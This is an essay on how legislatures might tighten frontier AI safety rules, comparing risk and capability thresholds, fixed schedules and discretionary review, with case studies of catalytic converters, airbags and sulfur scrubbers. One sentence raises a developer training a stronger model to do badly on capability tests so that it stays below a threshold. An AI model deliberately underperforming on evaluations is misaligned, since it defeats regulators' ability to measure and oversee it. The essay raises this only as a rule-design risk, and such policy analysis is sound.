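A legislature can't tell from a capability score how much danger it is accepting. It needs a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have these. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one chance in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

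Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter. They would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds to decide whether a model may go ahead.

Suppose a regulator will accept at most a one in 1,000 chance per year that criminals use a given model to cause a $10 billion loss. If 20 criminal groups are likely to try, each group's chance of success has to stay below about one in 20,000. The capability threshold is the test score at which a model without safeguards would raise a group's chance to that level, and above that score the developer needs safeguards. If a model would otherwise give each group a one in 2,000 chance, the safeguards have to stop nine attempts out of ten. If a later model would raise that chance to one in 200, they have to stop 99 out of 100.

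In this example, the limit on risk stays the same, but the safeguards must fail one-tenth as often because the model has improved. The legislature gets steadily stricter requirements without setting a schedule or making predictions.

It is hard to convert a test score into a chance of one in 20,000, because no experiment with a few dozen volunteers can measure a probability that small. The estimate therefore depends on expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

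### A concrete rule at 205 points

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, proposes that a developer devote 25% of its computing power to safety once its models reach 205 on the ECI, and a growing share after that. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs.

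The threshold comes from comparing the worst AI attack with the worst nuclear accident. That accident, Chernobyl, caused about $700 billion in damage. For AI, ptd takes the worst attack so far to be the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which caused $3 billion to $6 billion in damage. The strongest public model at the time scored 169 on the ECI. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, used to double with about every five ECI points, so ptd assumes that every five points double the danger.

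Chernobyl cost between 117 and 233 times as much as the hack, which is about seven or eight doublings. If danger doubles every five points, an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl falls at 203 to 208 points. This is a rough version of the method Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to start from a level of harm and work back to a level of capability. The estimate is fragile, as ptd admits. If danger doubled every ten points, the same method would give a threshold of about 240.

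The share of computing is easier to judge. Larsen and Dean's example company devotes 4% of its computing to research on topics other than capabilities, and another 4% to classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. A law would have to specify whether classifiers count, because reaching 25% would take about three times as much safety computing if they do and six times as much if they don't.

The rule might tempt a developer to stop at 204. That would be fine if the developer slowed down and really held its models back, but the rule would have failed if the developer got that score by training a stronger model to do badly on the tests.

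ptd concedes that a rule of 25% for safety at 205 points looks like "a bad joke" next to plans that would cap research computing below 20% from the start. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top experts at about 210 points, only five higher. But ptd thinks companies might accept the rule, and that it would set a precedent for stronger ones.

### What a wrong date costs

A legislature could try to turn the same rule into a date. Epoch AI put the record score at 174 in November 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the remaining 31 points would take 2.2 years, so the legislature would write early 2029 into the law. A more cautious legislature might choose the end of 2027. The table shows how each date would turn out at three rates of progress.

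| ECI points per year | Models reach 205 | Rule dated early 2029 | Rule dated end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (half the trend) | Spring 2031 | 2.2 years early | 3.3 years early |
| 14 (the trend) | Early 2029 | On time | 1.1 years early |
| 28 (twice the trend) | End of 2027 | 1.1 years late | On time |

If the pace of progress doubles, a rule dated early 2029 would take effect 13 months after developers' models reach the dangerous level. By then, the best model would score about 236. On ptd's crude assumption, that would make it around 70 times as dangerous as a model at the dangerous level.

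If the pace of progress halves, a scheduled date makes developers do safety research before the threshold would have required it. A company that would otherwise use 4% of its computing for safety must devote another 21% to it for 2.2 years. That equals more than five months of its total computing, and its customers may get slower or more expensive service. Still, a late date may allow a disaster, and an early one wastes less than it seems to, because the company keeps what it learns and, in Gan's model, early safety research is the most effective kind.

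Supporters of fixed schedules can reasonably reply that the legislature should choose the early date. That would protect against fast progress, but the rule could take effect long before it is needed. If the trend holds, the rule set for the end of 2027 applies 13 months too soon, and if the pace of progress halves, more than three years too soon. Developers would spend that time telling Congress, correctly, that the danger hadn't arrived.

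Forecasters can't narrow the range of likely dates much. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The milestones differ, and the institute polled its panel in April and May, before a remarkable half-year for AI. Even so, a gap of two decades is far too wide for a law with a single date.

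Forecasts can also change faster than a bill moves through Congress. Before the November update, even the AI Futures Project author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all the update's authors thought this was likely to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

Extending the trend line is also a forecast. To reach 210 points by the end of 2027, the best score would have to rise by about 31 points a year, more than twice its recent rate of 14. The AI Futures Project finds this plausible because it expects AI to speed up AI research. A legislature that relied on the 14-point trend would in effect be assuming that this speedup won't happen.

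### Too little warning

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they give developers little time for research. Because the tightening has no set date, a company can't easily plan for it in a chip contract, and an outside auditor can't tell investors when to expect customers.

The last stretch, from 205 to 210 points, would also take models only about four months at the current trend, or about two if the pace of progress doubled. That is enough time for a developer to move chips from one kind of research to another, but not to train a new generation of safety researchers or rebuild its data centers to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Lead time therefore matters less for ptd's rule, which requires a share of computing, than for Amodei's, which requires better safety.

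Supporters of thresholds reply that the law can include an early warning, a lower threshold at which preparation has to begin. One developer's policy, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, has "pre-hazard" thresholds, which are benchmark scores set conservatively because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. If a model exceeds a threshold, stricter measures come into force. The developer also plans to forecast from its models' performance how much training compute it would take to cross each threshold. Since a developer knows how large its next training runs will be, it can then estimate when it will cross a threshold and update the estimate as it learns more.

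How much warning this provides depends on the speed of progress. If developers need two years to prepare for 205 points, then at 14 points a year the warning has to come 28 points earlier, at 177. If the rate of progress then doubles, developers get only one year. To guarantee two years at the doubled rate, the warning would have to come at 149, which the best models have already passed. The score also rises in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record of 169 by five points, about four months' progress at the usual rate, so a single release could shorten the warning by months.

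An early-warning threshold therefore still requires a forecast, though errors in it matter less. The regulator has to guess how fast models will gain the next 28 points, but it can track their scores as they do. If scores start to climb faster, the later requirements take effect sooner without a new vote.

The two camps are also closer than their arguments suggest. A warning would be triggered at 177 points, only three above the November 2026 record, and at the current trend models would reach that level in early 2027. Someone who wants two years' notice before 205 should therefore want developers to start preparing almost immediately, much as supporters of a fixed schedule do. The two camps would still disagree about what should happen if progress then slowed. A fixed schedule would impose the full requirement in 2029 anyway, while a threshold would delay it until models reached 205.

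## The case for leaving each tightening to later judgment

Fixed schedules and capability thresholds tighten standards at different times, but both require the legislature to decide in advance what developers will have to do. Supporters of discretionary review think nobody knows enough yet to make that decision well. If a law required the wrong safeguard starting in 2029, every developer would have to adopt it, and the companies selling it would lobby to keep the requirement.

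Legislators already had a proven safety device when they regulated cars. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. The law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026), who recounts this history in *Catalytic Regulation*, thinks AI has no comparable safety device yet. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could meet a scheduled increase in the required score just by training a stronger model.

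Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also describe the science of AI evaluation as immature. They want lawmakers to be able to change the number attached to a measure or replace the measure altogether. They warn that early choices can shape a technology's path for a long time, but they take this as a reason to assess risks early, since developers make lasting choices whether or not a legislature acts.

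### Laws that aimed at the wrong target

Technology has overtaken laws before. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once.

Their AI example is SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model, R1, on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and later training, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, California would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold.

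The EU had similar trouble with its AI Act, according to the policy writer Anton Leicht in *A Moving Target*. Its drafters first aimed at finished AI products, then added duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers then found they could get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which the threshold doesn't count.

These examples mostly concern which products or models a law covers. They are weaker evidence against committing to a date, because a legislature could fix the date and let an agency update the definitions.

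The same reasoning counts against promising not to regulate. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Leicht opposed the ban, as did Winter and Bullock, partly because governments might need to act before it ran out.

### What a year of waiting can be worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory for business investments in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory can't get its money back if demand collapses, so it should build now only if the factory is worth more than its cost plus the value of being able to decide later with better information.

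Suppose a legislature can require either of two safeguards. Only one works, with equal odds for each, and a year of testing will reveal which. Each costs the industry $40 billion to build, and nobody can recover the money. The one that works prevents $10 billion of damage a year, and the need for it ends after ten years.

If the legislature picks a safeguard now and sticks with it, it has an even chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. That is worth $50 billion on average, or $10 billion after the $40 billion cost. If it waits, it loses a year of protection but always picks the right safeguard. It then prevents $90 billion of damage at the same cost, for a net benefit of $50 billion.

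The legislature could also require one safeguard now and switch if it turns out to be wrong, or require both at once. The first column of figures in the table shows that waiting is better than either choice, because the first often makes the industry pay twice and the second always does. The other two columns each change one assumption. In one, there is a 5% chance that models without a working safeguard will cause a $1 trillion disaster during the first year. In the other, the regulator takes four years to act on what it learns.

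| Choice (average net benefit, $ billion) | Basic case | Risk of disaster in first year | Four-year delay after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require one now and keep it | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Require one now, switch if wrong | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| Require both now | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Wait a year, then require the one that works | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Waiting stops being the best choice once the chance of the disaster exceeds 3%. If the disaster were human extinction, the threshold would be far lower. Winter and Bullock answer that strict rules can also do irreversible harm, if they delay an AI system that would have prevented a war or a pandemic. That possibility makes the comparison harder, but it doesn't show that waiting is better.

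A delay of more than three years reverses the result, which is a serious problem if an enforceable US rule takes four to six years. At six years, the safeguard in the example would cost more than the damage it could still prevent.

The result also depends on how likely the tests are to give an answer. If the legislature would have to require both safeguards after inconclusive tests, waiting is best only if the chance of an answer is above one in four. Lifland doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Researchers might still learn sooner which monitoring tools or security measures work, so the case for waiting is stronger for some safeguards than for others.

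### Preparing without committing

Passing a statute and staffing an agency would take up much of the four to six years, and a legislature can do both before anyone knows which safeguard works. Winter and Bullock recommend roughly this approach. They would avoid heavy regulation for now, but they want governments to spend almost unlimited money and effort preparing to regulate.

Their first priority is information, so they want developers to report on their models to the government, outside auditors to check those reports, and the law to protect employees who warn officials of danger. Such duties can be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also want the government to hire more experts than its current work requires, and perhaps to keep private-sector specialists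 in reserve for emergencies.

They accept some commitments, and list if-then rules among the flexible tools a regulator could use. That puts them fairly close to supporters of capability thresholds. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use such powers to punish a company it dislikes.

Governments that haven't prepared can still act quickly, but their actions tend to be crude. In 2026, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled the models for every customer.

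Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to try to slow AI development soon. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they might shut down a lab or two or ban new models. He suggests preparing three methods and using them in sequence: limits on resources such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress developers can make at a time. But he sees flaws in many available mechanisms, and he thinks resource limits, the type of rule Larsen and Dean propose, are fairly easy to game. His argument supports designing several mechanisms now, but a legislature could do that without scheduling any of them.

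### Defenses outside the AI companies

The danger of a model also depends on how well society can defend itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defense in addition to making the models themselves safe. They think the most neglected kind is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

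Setting a standard years ahead is harder because the danger a model poses depends partly on the defenses against it. A model that can find flaws in old hospital software is much less dangerous once hospitals have fixed those flaws. A legislature choosing a capability threshold in 2026 would have to guess how good both the models and such defenses will be in 2030.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. If that gap persists, a threshold based on ordinary benchmarks could impose duties before models have the ability that worries legislators.

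They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they don't argue directly against scheduled standards. But they object to treating slower progress as the main protection and want serious reform of existing institutions. If reform helped regulators act within one year of learning something instead of four, waiting would again be the best choice in the example above, with a net benefit of $40 billion.

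### The tools of discretion

One tool is a review on a fixed cycle, as in ARI's blueprint. A legislature can make such a review harder to ignore by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and reasons, even when it decides to change nothing.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. This removes obsolete requirements without a repeal, but it can also remove good ones if the legislature doesn't act. A review clause would leave the law in place in that case. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became US law in 2023, so a useful safety rule that needed Congress to renew it could easily lapse.

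A legislature can also give an agency the power to update definitions. An earlier version of SB 1047, for example, would have let a regulator update the definition of the models the bill covered. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. Delegation makes that less certain. It also gives unelected officials more power, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can give them.

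Arbel would rather reward safety than require it. He proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and a presidential medal for the best work. A tax credit could change how even a company with plenty of money divides its resources. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and later gave the team 1 to 2%.

Customers could also get a credit of perhaps 10% for using AI services with a safety certificate. Officials would update the criteria once or twice a year as knowledge improved. It would still be hard to tell safety research from capability research. A reckless developer could also turn the money down, and Arbel agrees that incentives alone may not bring everyone up to a high standard.

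### Who gains from demanding rules

Strict rules can protect the companies that already lead the market. An audit program that costs $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Exemptions for small companies help, but a growing company still faces the full cost when it outgrows the exemption. A schedule written in 2026 would also suit the methods of the companies that lead in 2026, because later rivals won't have had a chance to object.

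Critics on the right and left share this suspicion. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site The Patriot Post, accuses AI companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they can form a cartel. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the argument in more detail. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has.

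However, Karpf calls for the government to enforce the law more aggressively, so he gives little support to waiting. Deciding on each tightening later doesn't remove the incumbents' advantage either. Newcomers can speak at each review, but the largest companies can afford to send lawyers to all of them.

### The cost of leaving it to the regulator

Supporters of fixed schedules and supporters of thresholds both worry about delay. An agency has to gather evidence, propose a rule and defend it in court, while a developer only has to raise doubts to delay it. Time inconsistency makes the problem worse, because developers that expect the regulator to relent have less reason to prepare.

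Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules once policymakers have more evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this is too slow if powerful AI is only one or two years away, as Amodei estimated. By November 2026 he was proposing binding thresholds.

Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects outside evaluators who earn much less to end up applying for jobs there, and evaluators who earn the same would depend on money from the industry they are judging. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that both the US and the EU struggle to hire AI experts. A legislature writing a schedule has the same disadvantage, but it has to win the argument for tightening only once.

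A more serious problem is that the example above assumes testing will give an answer after a year whatever the legislature does. Developers would run many of the tests, and a company that will have to spend billions once someone identifies a working safeguard has little reason to hurry. If it needed a working safeguard by 2029, it would have a strong reason to find out which one works. So a deadline can prompt the research whose results supporters of discretion want to wait for.

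The case for discretion would be stronger if researchers were quickly learning which safeguards work without a legal deadline, if safety requirements written two or three years ago already looked misguided, and if early accidents were usually small enough to learn from. The most useful figure would be the time between good evidence of a danger and a binding rule against it. If agencies usually acted within a year or so, even over the industry's objections, there would be much less reason to commit in advance. US car safety rules, which an agency sets at its own discretion, provide one long record to check.

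## Did announced standards bring the technology into being?

In 1970, the US government set two demanding requirements for carmakers. Congress wrote exhaust limits into a statute, and a safety agency required automatic crash protection under a rule that it could later change on its own. Carmakers fought both. By 1975, most new cars had catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Airbags didn't become standard equipment until the late 1980s.

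### A device carmakers had turned down

The idea of the converter predates 1970. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, traces it to the 1950s. In 1957, the carmakers' joint research group concluded that catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from exhaust. It also listed serious problems, including noise, size and the lead in gasoline, which ruins a catalyst.

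A 1963 California law required exhaust controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964, the carmakers said they couldn't install any before the 1967 model year. In June, the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from companies outside the car industry. In August, the carmakers announced that they could install their own controls on 1966 models.

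The carmakers adjusted their engines, and most added a pump that blew extra air into them. None of these controls was a catalytic converter. Dexter notes that only Chrysler's system was cheaper than the outsiders' devices, while the others cost about the same.

In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, as Judge Leventhal (1973) recounts in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. On the last day of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of at least 90% in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by model year 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

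The law allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the limits for one year if the companies had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology wasn't available and a suspension was essential to the public interest. Ford's Lee Iacocca warned that the limits "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

### One test car in 500

By April 1972, five companies had asked for the extra year. The EPA held three weeks of hearings and collected data on 500 test cars. Only one car had met the limits for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and nobody had driven a car with a complete 1975 system for 50,000 miles.

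The companies that made catalysts were more hopeful than those that would have to buy them. Dexter reports that Engelhard, a metals and chemicals company, said its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and should last for 50,000. Ford, its development partner, replied that Engelhard had used unusually pure gasoline and oil that drivers wouldn't be able to buy.

Officials had trouble checking either side's claims. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit forbade carmakers to share research on emission controls, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum. The EPA had to build its own knowledge of the technology through the hearings.

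William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the suspension in May 1972. His staff had predicted each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford's hydrocarbons they used a factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. A car emitting 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, well below the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 under the Academy's, almost twice the limit.

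In February 1973, the court of appeals sent the decision back to the EPA. Leventhal wanted a reliable prediction that the technology would be ready, and he doubted several of the EPA's assumptions. He didn't require that the technology already exist, because companies could keep improving it before production began.

Leventhal also compared the harm from wrongly granting a delay with the harm from wrongly refusing one. The Academy expected a one-year delay to have little effect on pollution, because the 1974 limits were already fairly strict. Wrongly refusing the delay could stop production in an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct such a mistake by relaxing the limits later. Leventhal replied that late relief would hurt the company that had prepared best. At the time this seemed to be Ford, whose cars would have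 had expensive equipment that made them drive worse than its rivals' cars.

This is a version of the hold-up problem that Gersbach and Glazer described. Everyone could see that the government wouldn't shut down the car industry, and Leventhal wrote that it would "undoubtedly never" use its power to do so. A company could therefore lose money by expecting the government to enforce the law.

### What the deadline produced

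The companies had kept working while the refusal stood. Ruckelshaus's second decision, which the Senate Committee on Public Works printed in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), describes eleven months of rapid progress. Six General Motors cars had now finished 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits while two came close. EPA staff were confident that General Motors could comply for at least 93% of its sales and Ford for 55%. The figure was 26% for American Motors and zero for Chrysler.

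That came to 66% of the industry's sales, which Ruckelshaus didn't consider enough. He also worried about mass production, because the industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year and had bought machinery before finishing the designs. Two of the six suppliers that testified shared this worry, even though a delay would cost them business, and he gave their evidence particular weight.

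In April 1973, he granted the extra year but set interim limits. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national total, had to meet limits that he believed would require converters. Most cars elsewhere could probably meet their limits without them. Companies would learn to make converters on a small scale before they had to put them on every car.

They went further than he required, fitting converters to most new passenger cars sold in the US for model year 1975, the year Congress had originally named. Oil prices had risen sharply in the meantime, and with a converter to clean the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine to save fuel.

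The original limits came much later. The table combines the EPA's 1973 figures with the dates in Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. All limits are in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Car without controls | Limit for 1974 | Limit promised in 1970 | Promised model year | Actual limit for 1975 | Model year the promised limit took effect |
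|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 28 | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 (1.0 from 1981) |

In 1975, the national limits covered 58% of the remaining distance to the target for hydrocarbons, 53% for carbon monoxide, and none for nitrogen oxides. The promised limit on nitrogen oxides took effect 18 years late.

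Both the EPA and Congress delayed the standards. In June 1974, Congress froze the limits for model years 1975 and 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). A year later, President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb, Administrator of the Federal Energy Administration* (1975). He asked partly because converters produced sulfuric acid, in amounts that a White House (1975) summary called a significant risk to public health. In August 1977, Congress set the final dates and loosened the nitrogen-oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0.

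Another regulation also supported the deadline. Leaded gasoline could ruin even a perfected catalyst within a few tanks, and carmakers had no control over what filling stations sold. The EPA therefore required cars with converters to use unleaded gasoline, a step that *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates to 1974. Without this requirement, the 1975 limits might well have failed however hard the companies worked.

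### The converter that met the original limits

The first converters did not reduce nitrogen oxides. To do that, the industry needed a "three-way" converter, which removes all three pollutants but works well only if the engine receives almost exactly 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust has to measure the mixture continuously so that the engine can correct it.

In early 1975, General Motors' head of environmental affairs called this "a theoretical possibility". In 1976, Volvo obtained certification for a car that used it. The car met California's 1977 limits and the full federal limits that Congress had originally set for 1976. Volvo therefore reached the 1970 law's target about a year late, in one four-cylinder car.

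When Congress loosened the nitrogen-oxide limit in 1977, it knew that a car could meet the old limit, but it also had some reason to hesitate. As late as September 1978, no company was selling a three-way system on a six- or eight-cylinder engine, which most American cars had. The platinum-group metals in the converter came almost entirely from South Africa and the Soviet Union. Companies soon solved the engine problem, and General Motors planned to use three-way converters on all its 1981 cars.

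Dexter says tightening federal and Californian limits created the demand, but he gives suppliers and foreign competitors much of the credit for the product. Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of rising Swedish wages and a strong currency, so they competed on technology. Dexter thinks that without them, nobody might have shown that the system was practical, and Congress might have weakened the limits further. It helped that at least one company had more to gain from meeting the standard than from arguing that it couldn't be met.

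### What the patents show

Converters appeared when the law required them, but they might have appeared anyway. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell looked for evidence in 2,098 successful US patent applications for emission controls, filed by companies between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission equipment. They then tested whether a higher cost in one year was followed by more patents the next year, and repeated the test for seven separate periods.

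The link was clear in two periods, 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress passed its two strictest laws. It was absent or slightly negative in the others. Patenting declined after the mid-1970s and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, a stretch in which no new tightening was coming. Carmakers and their suppliers both followed this pattern. Over the whole period, the number of other car patents didn't explain the pattern.

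The timing is more convincing than the exact estimates. Lee and colleagues assumed that the cost of emission devices stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, so their figure for the first period rests on very little variation in stringency. A companion study, *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007), estimated a single effect for 1968 to 1998 and found no significant link between cost and emission patents. Lee and colleagues reasonably point out that this averages busy decades with the quiet 1980s, but the result still depends on how one divides up the years.

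Patents also measure ideas, good and bad, and an important patent counts the same as a trivial one. A surge in patents therefore doesn't show that drivers got the technology. In the companion study, the 6,357 safety patents rise and fall over the decades in much the same way as the emission patents, although the safety rules put far less new equipment into cars in the 1970s.

### Fuel prices, foreign rivals and California

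Fuel prices do not explain the patents well. The surge began before the oil shock of late 1973. Patenting then fell while fuel was expensive and rose again in the 1990s, when fuel was cheap. High fuel prices probably did, however, encourage companies to put converters on more cars in 1975 than the EPA required.

Foreign competition matters more. In 1975, Honda introduced an engine that met that year's limits without a catalytic converter. The EPA had concluded in 1973 that several unconventional engines could meet even the original 1975 limits, though no company could build enough of them in time. But imports took a growing share of the American market through the 1980s, when patenting was low. Competition seems to have spurred work on emissions mainly when there was a new limit to meet.

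Lee, Veloso and Hounshell also tested whether the law made American companies more inventive than foreign ones. They found some evidence that it did in the early 1970s. The effect disappeared for the 1990s once they took foreign companies' patents into account, so by then American and foreign companies were responding to much the same pressures.

California's influence is hard to separate from that of the federal law. The state certified the first catalysts and had stricter limits for most of the period, and both the EPA's phase-in and Volvo's three-way converter started there. But California also announced its limits in advance, so they support the same conclusion whichever government deserves the credit.

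The best evidence that the law mattered comes from Europe, where the same companies sold cars with the same knowledge and fuel prices were higher. Most cars sold there had no converter until the late 1980s, although Volvo had been fitting them to cars for California since 1976. European law in effect made converters compulsory on all new cars only in 1993. Carmakers evidently didn't add converters just because they knew how to make them.

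A later episode suggests that carmakers also valued knowing the rules in advance. In the late 1990s, they voluntarily joined a national program with stricter limits than federal law required, because the EPA offered them stable rules and brought federal and Californian requirements closer together. The program also followed a schedule, under which cleaner cars would make up a larger share of sales in the northeastern states in 1999 and 2000 and across the country from 2001.

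### An agency that could move its own deadline

By 1970, roughly four in five American vehicles had seat belts, but only 25 to 30% of motorists wore them. The safety agency therefore ordered "passive restraints", which protect people without requiring them to do anything. Front seats needed them by July 1973 and all seats by July 1974. To comply, a car had to hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour without certain injuries to a dummy inside. This was a performance standard like the exhaust limits, and officials made it clear they expected airbags.

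General Motors put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for a trial in 1973, ordered parts for 100,000 cars and offered airbags as an option from 1974. It sold only 10,000. Meanwhile, the agency had agreed to accept instead a device that stopped the car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated the device, and Congress soon stopped the agency from requiring it. General Motors withdrew its airbags and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

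The agency postponed and rewrote the requirement through the 1970s, then rescinded it in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983, and the agency issued a new rule in 1984. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, 15 years after the original deadline.

Gerard and Lave, two Carnegie Mellon researchers, made the best-known attempt to explain the contrast. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) examines the exhaust limits, and *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) compares them with the airbag rule. Gerard and Lave argue that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects which technologies companies develop and sell. In Lee, Hounshell and Veloso's summary of their reasoning, the EPA was more credible because it could not grant long delays without Congress. The safety agency could delay its own standard, so carmakers had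 more to gain from fighting that standard.

Congress did delay the exhaust limits, but it named new dates when it dropped old ones, and the EPA had to set interim limits when it granted a suspension. A carmaker in 1974 could therefore expect to need catalytic converters eventually, even if it didn't know when, whereas it could reasonably hope never to need airbags.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave assume carmakers had suitable technology in both cases. Selling an early airbag doesn't mean the whole system was ready. Early airbags could injure people sitting out of position. Seat belts were also a much cheaper way to save lives, if people could be persuaded to wear them. And by the late 1980s buyers had become more willing to pay for safety. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 15-year gap came from the agency's freedom to retreat.

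The airbag rule seems to have led some companies to do research, even though most of them didn't sell the results for years. In the patent data, higher compliance costs went with more airbag patents but not with more seat belt patents.

### Sulfur: what a rule asks companies to invent

Coal-burning power plants show how the wording of a standard can steer research. Under the 1970 Act, the EPA limited the sulfur dioxide that new plants could emit, which created a market for scrubbers that remove it from the smoke. In *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (2005), Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell found that the rules stimulated invention and led to better and cheaper scrubbers.

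From 1979, the EPA required every new coal plant to remove up to 90% of the sulfur, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. In 1990, Congress changed the approach. Plants would need a permit for each ton they emitted and could trade these permits.

The economist David Popp compared the two systems in *Pollution control innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), using patents and data from individual plants. Under the older rules, companies patented many inventions that made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur. After 1990, new inventions also improved sulfur removal.

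Suppose a plant's coal would release 100,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year without controls. If the law requires 90% removal, the owner gains nothing from a scrubber that removes 95%. If the owner must instead buy permits at $200 a ton, the better scrubber saves 5,000 permits a year, worth $1 million.

Both rules therefore led to inventions, and the older one did so without a market in permits. But companies improved what the rule made valuable. If an AI law scheduled a particular kind of audit for 2030, that kind of audit would probably become cheaper. Developers would have little reason to look for better ways to detect dangerous behavior unless the law also rewarded results.

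### California's electric cars

In 1990, California set a target that was further from anything on the market. It required 2% of the cars that the largest carmakers sold in the state to be emission-free by 1998, with the share rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice, this meant battery-powered cars.

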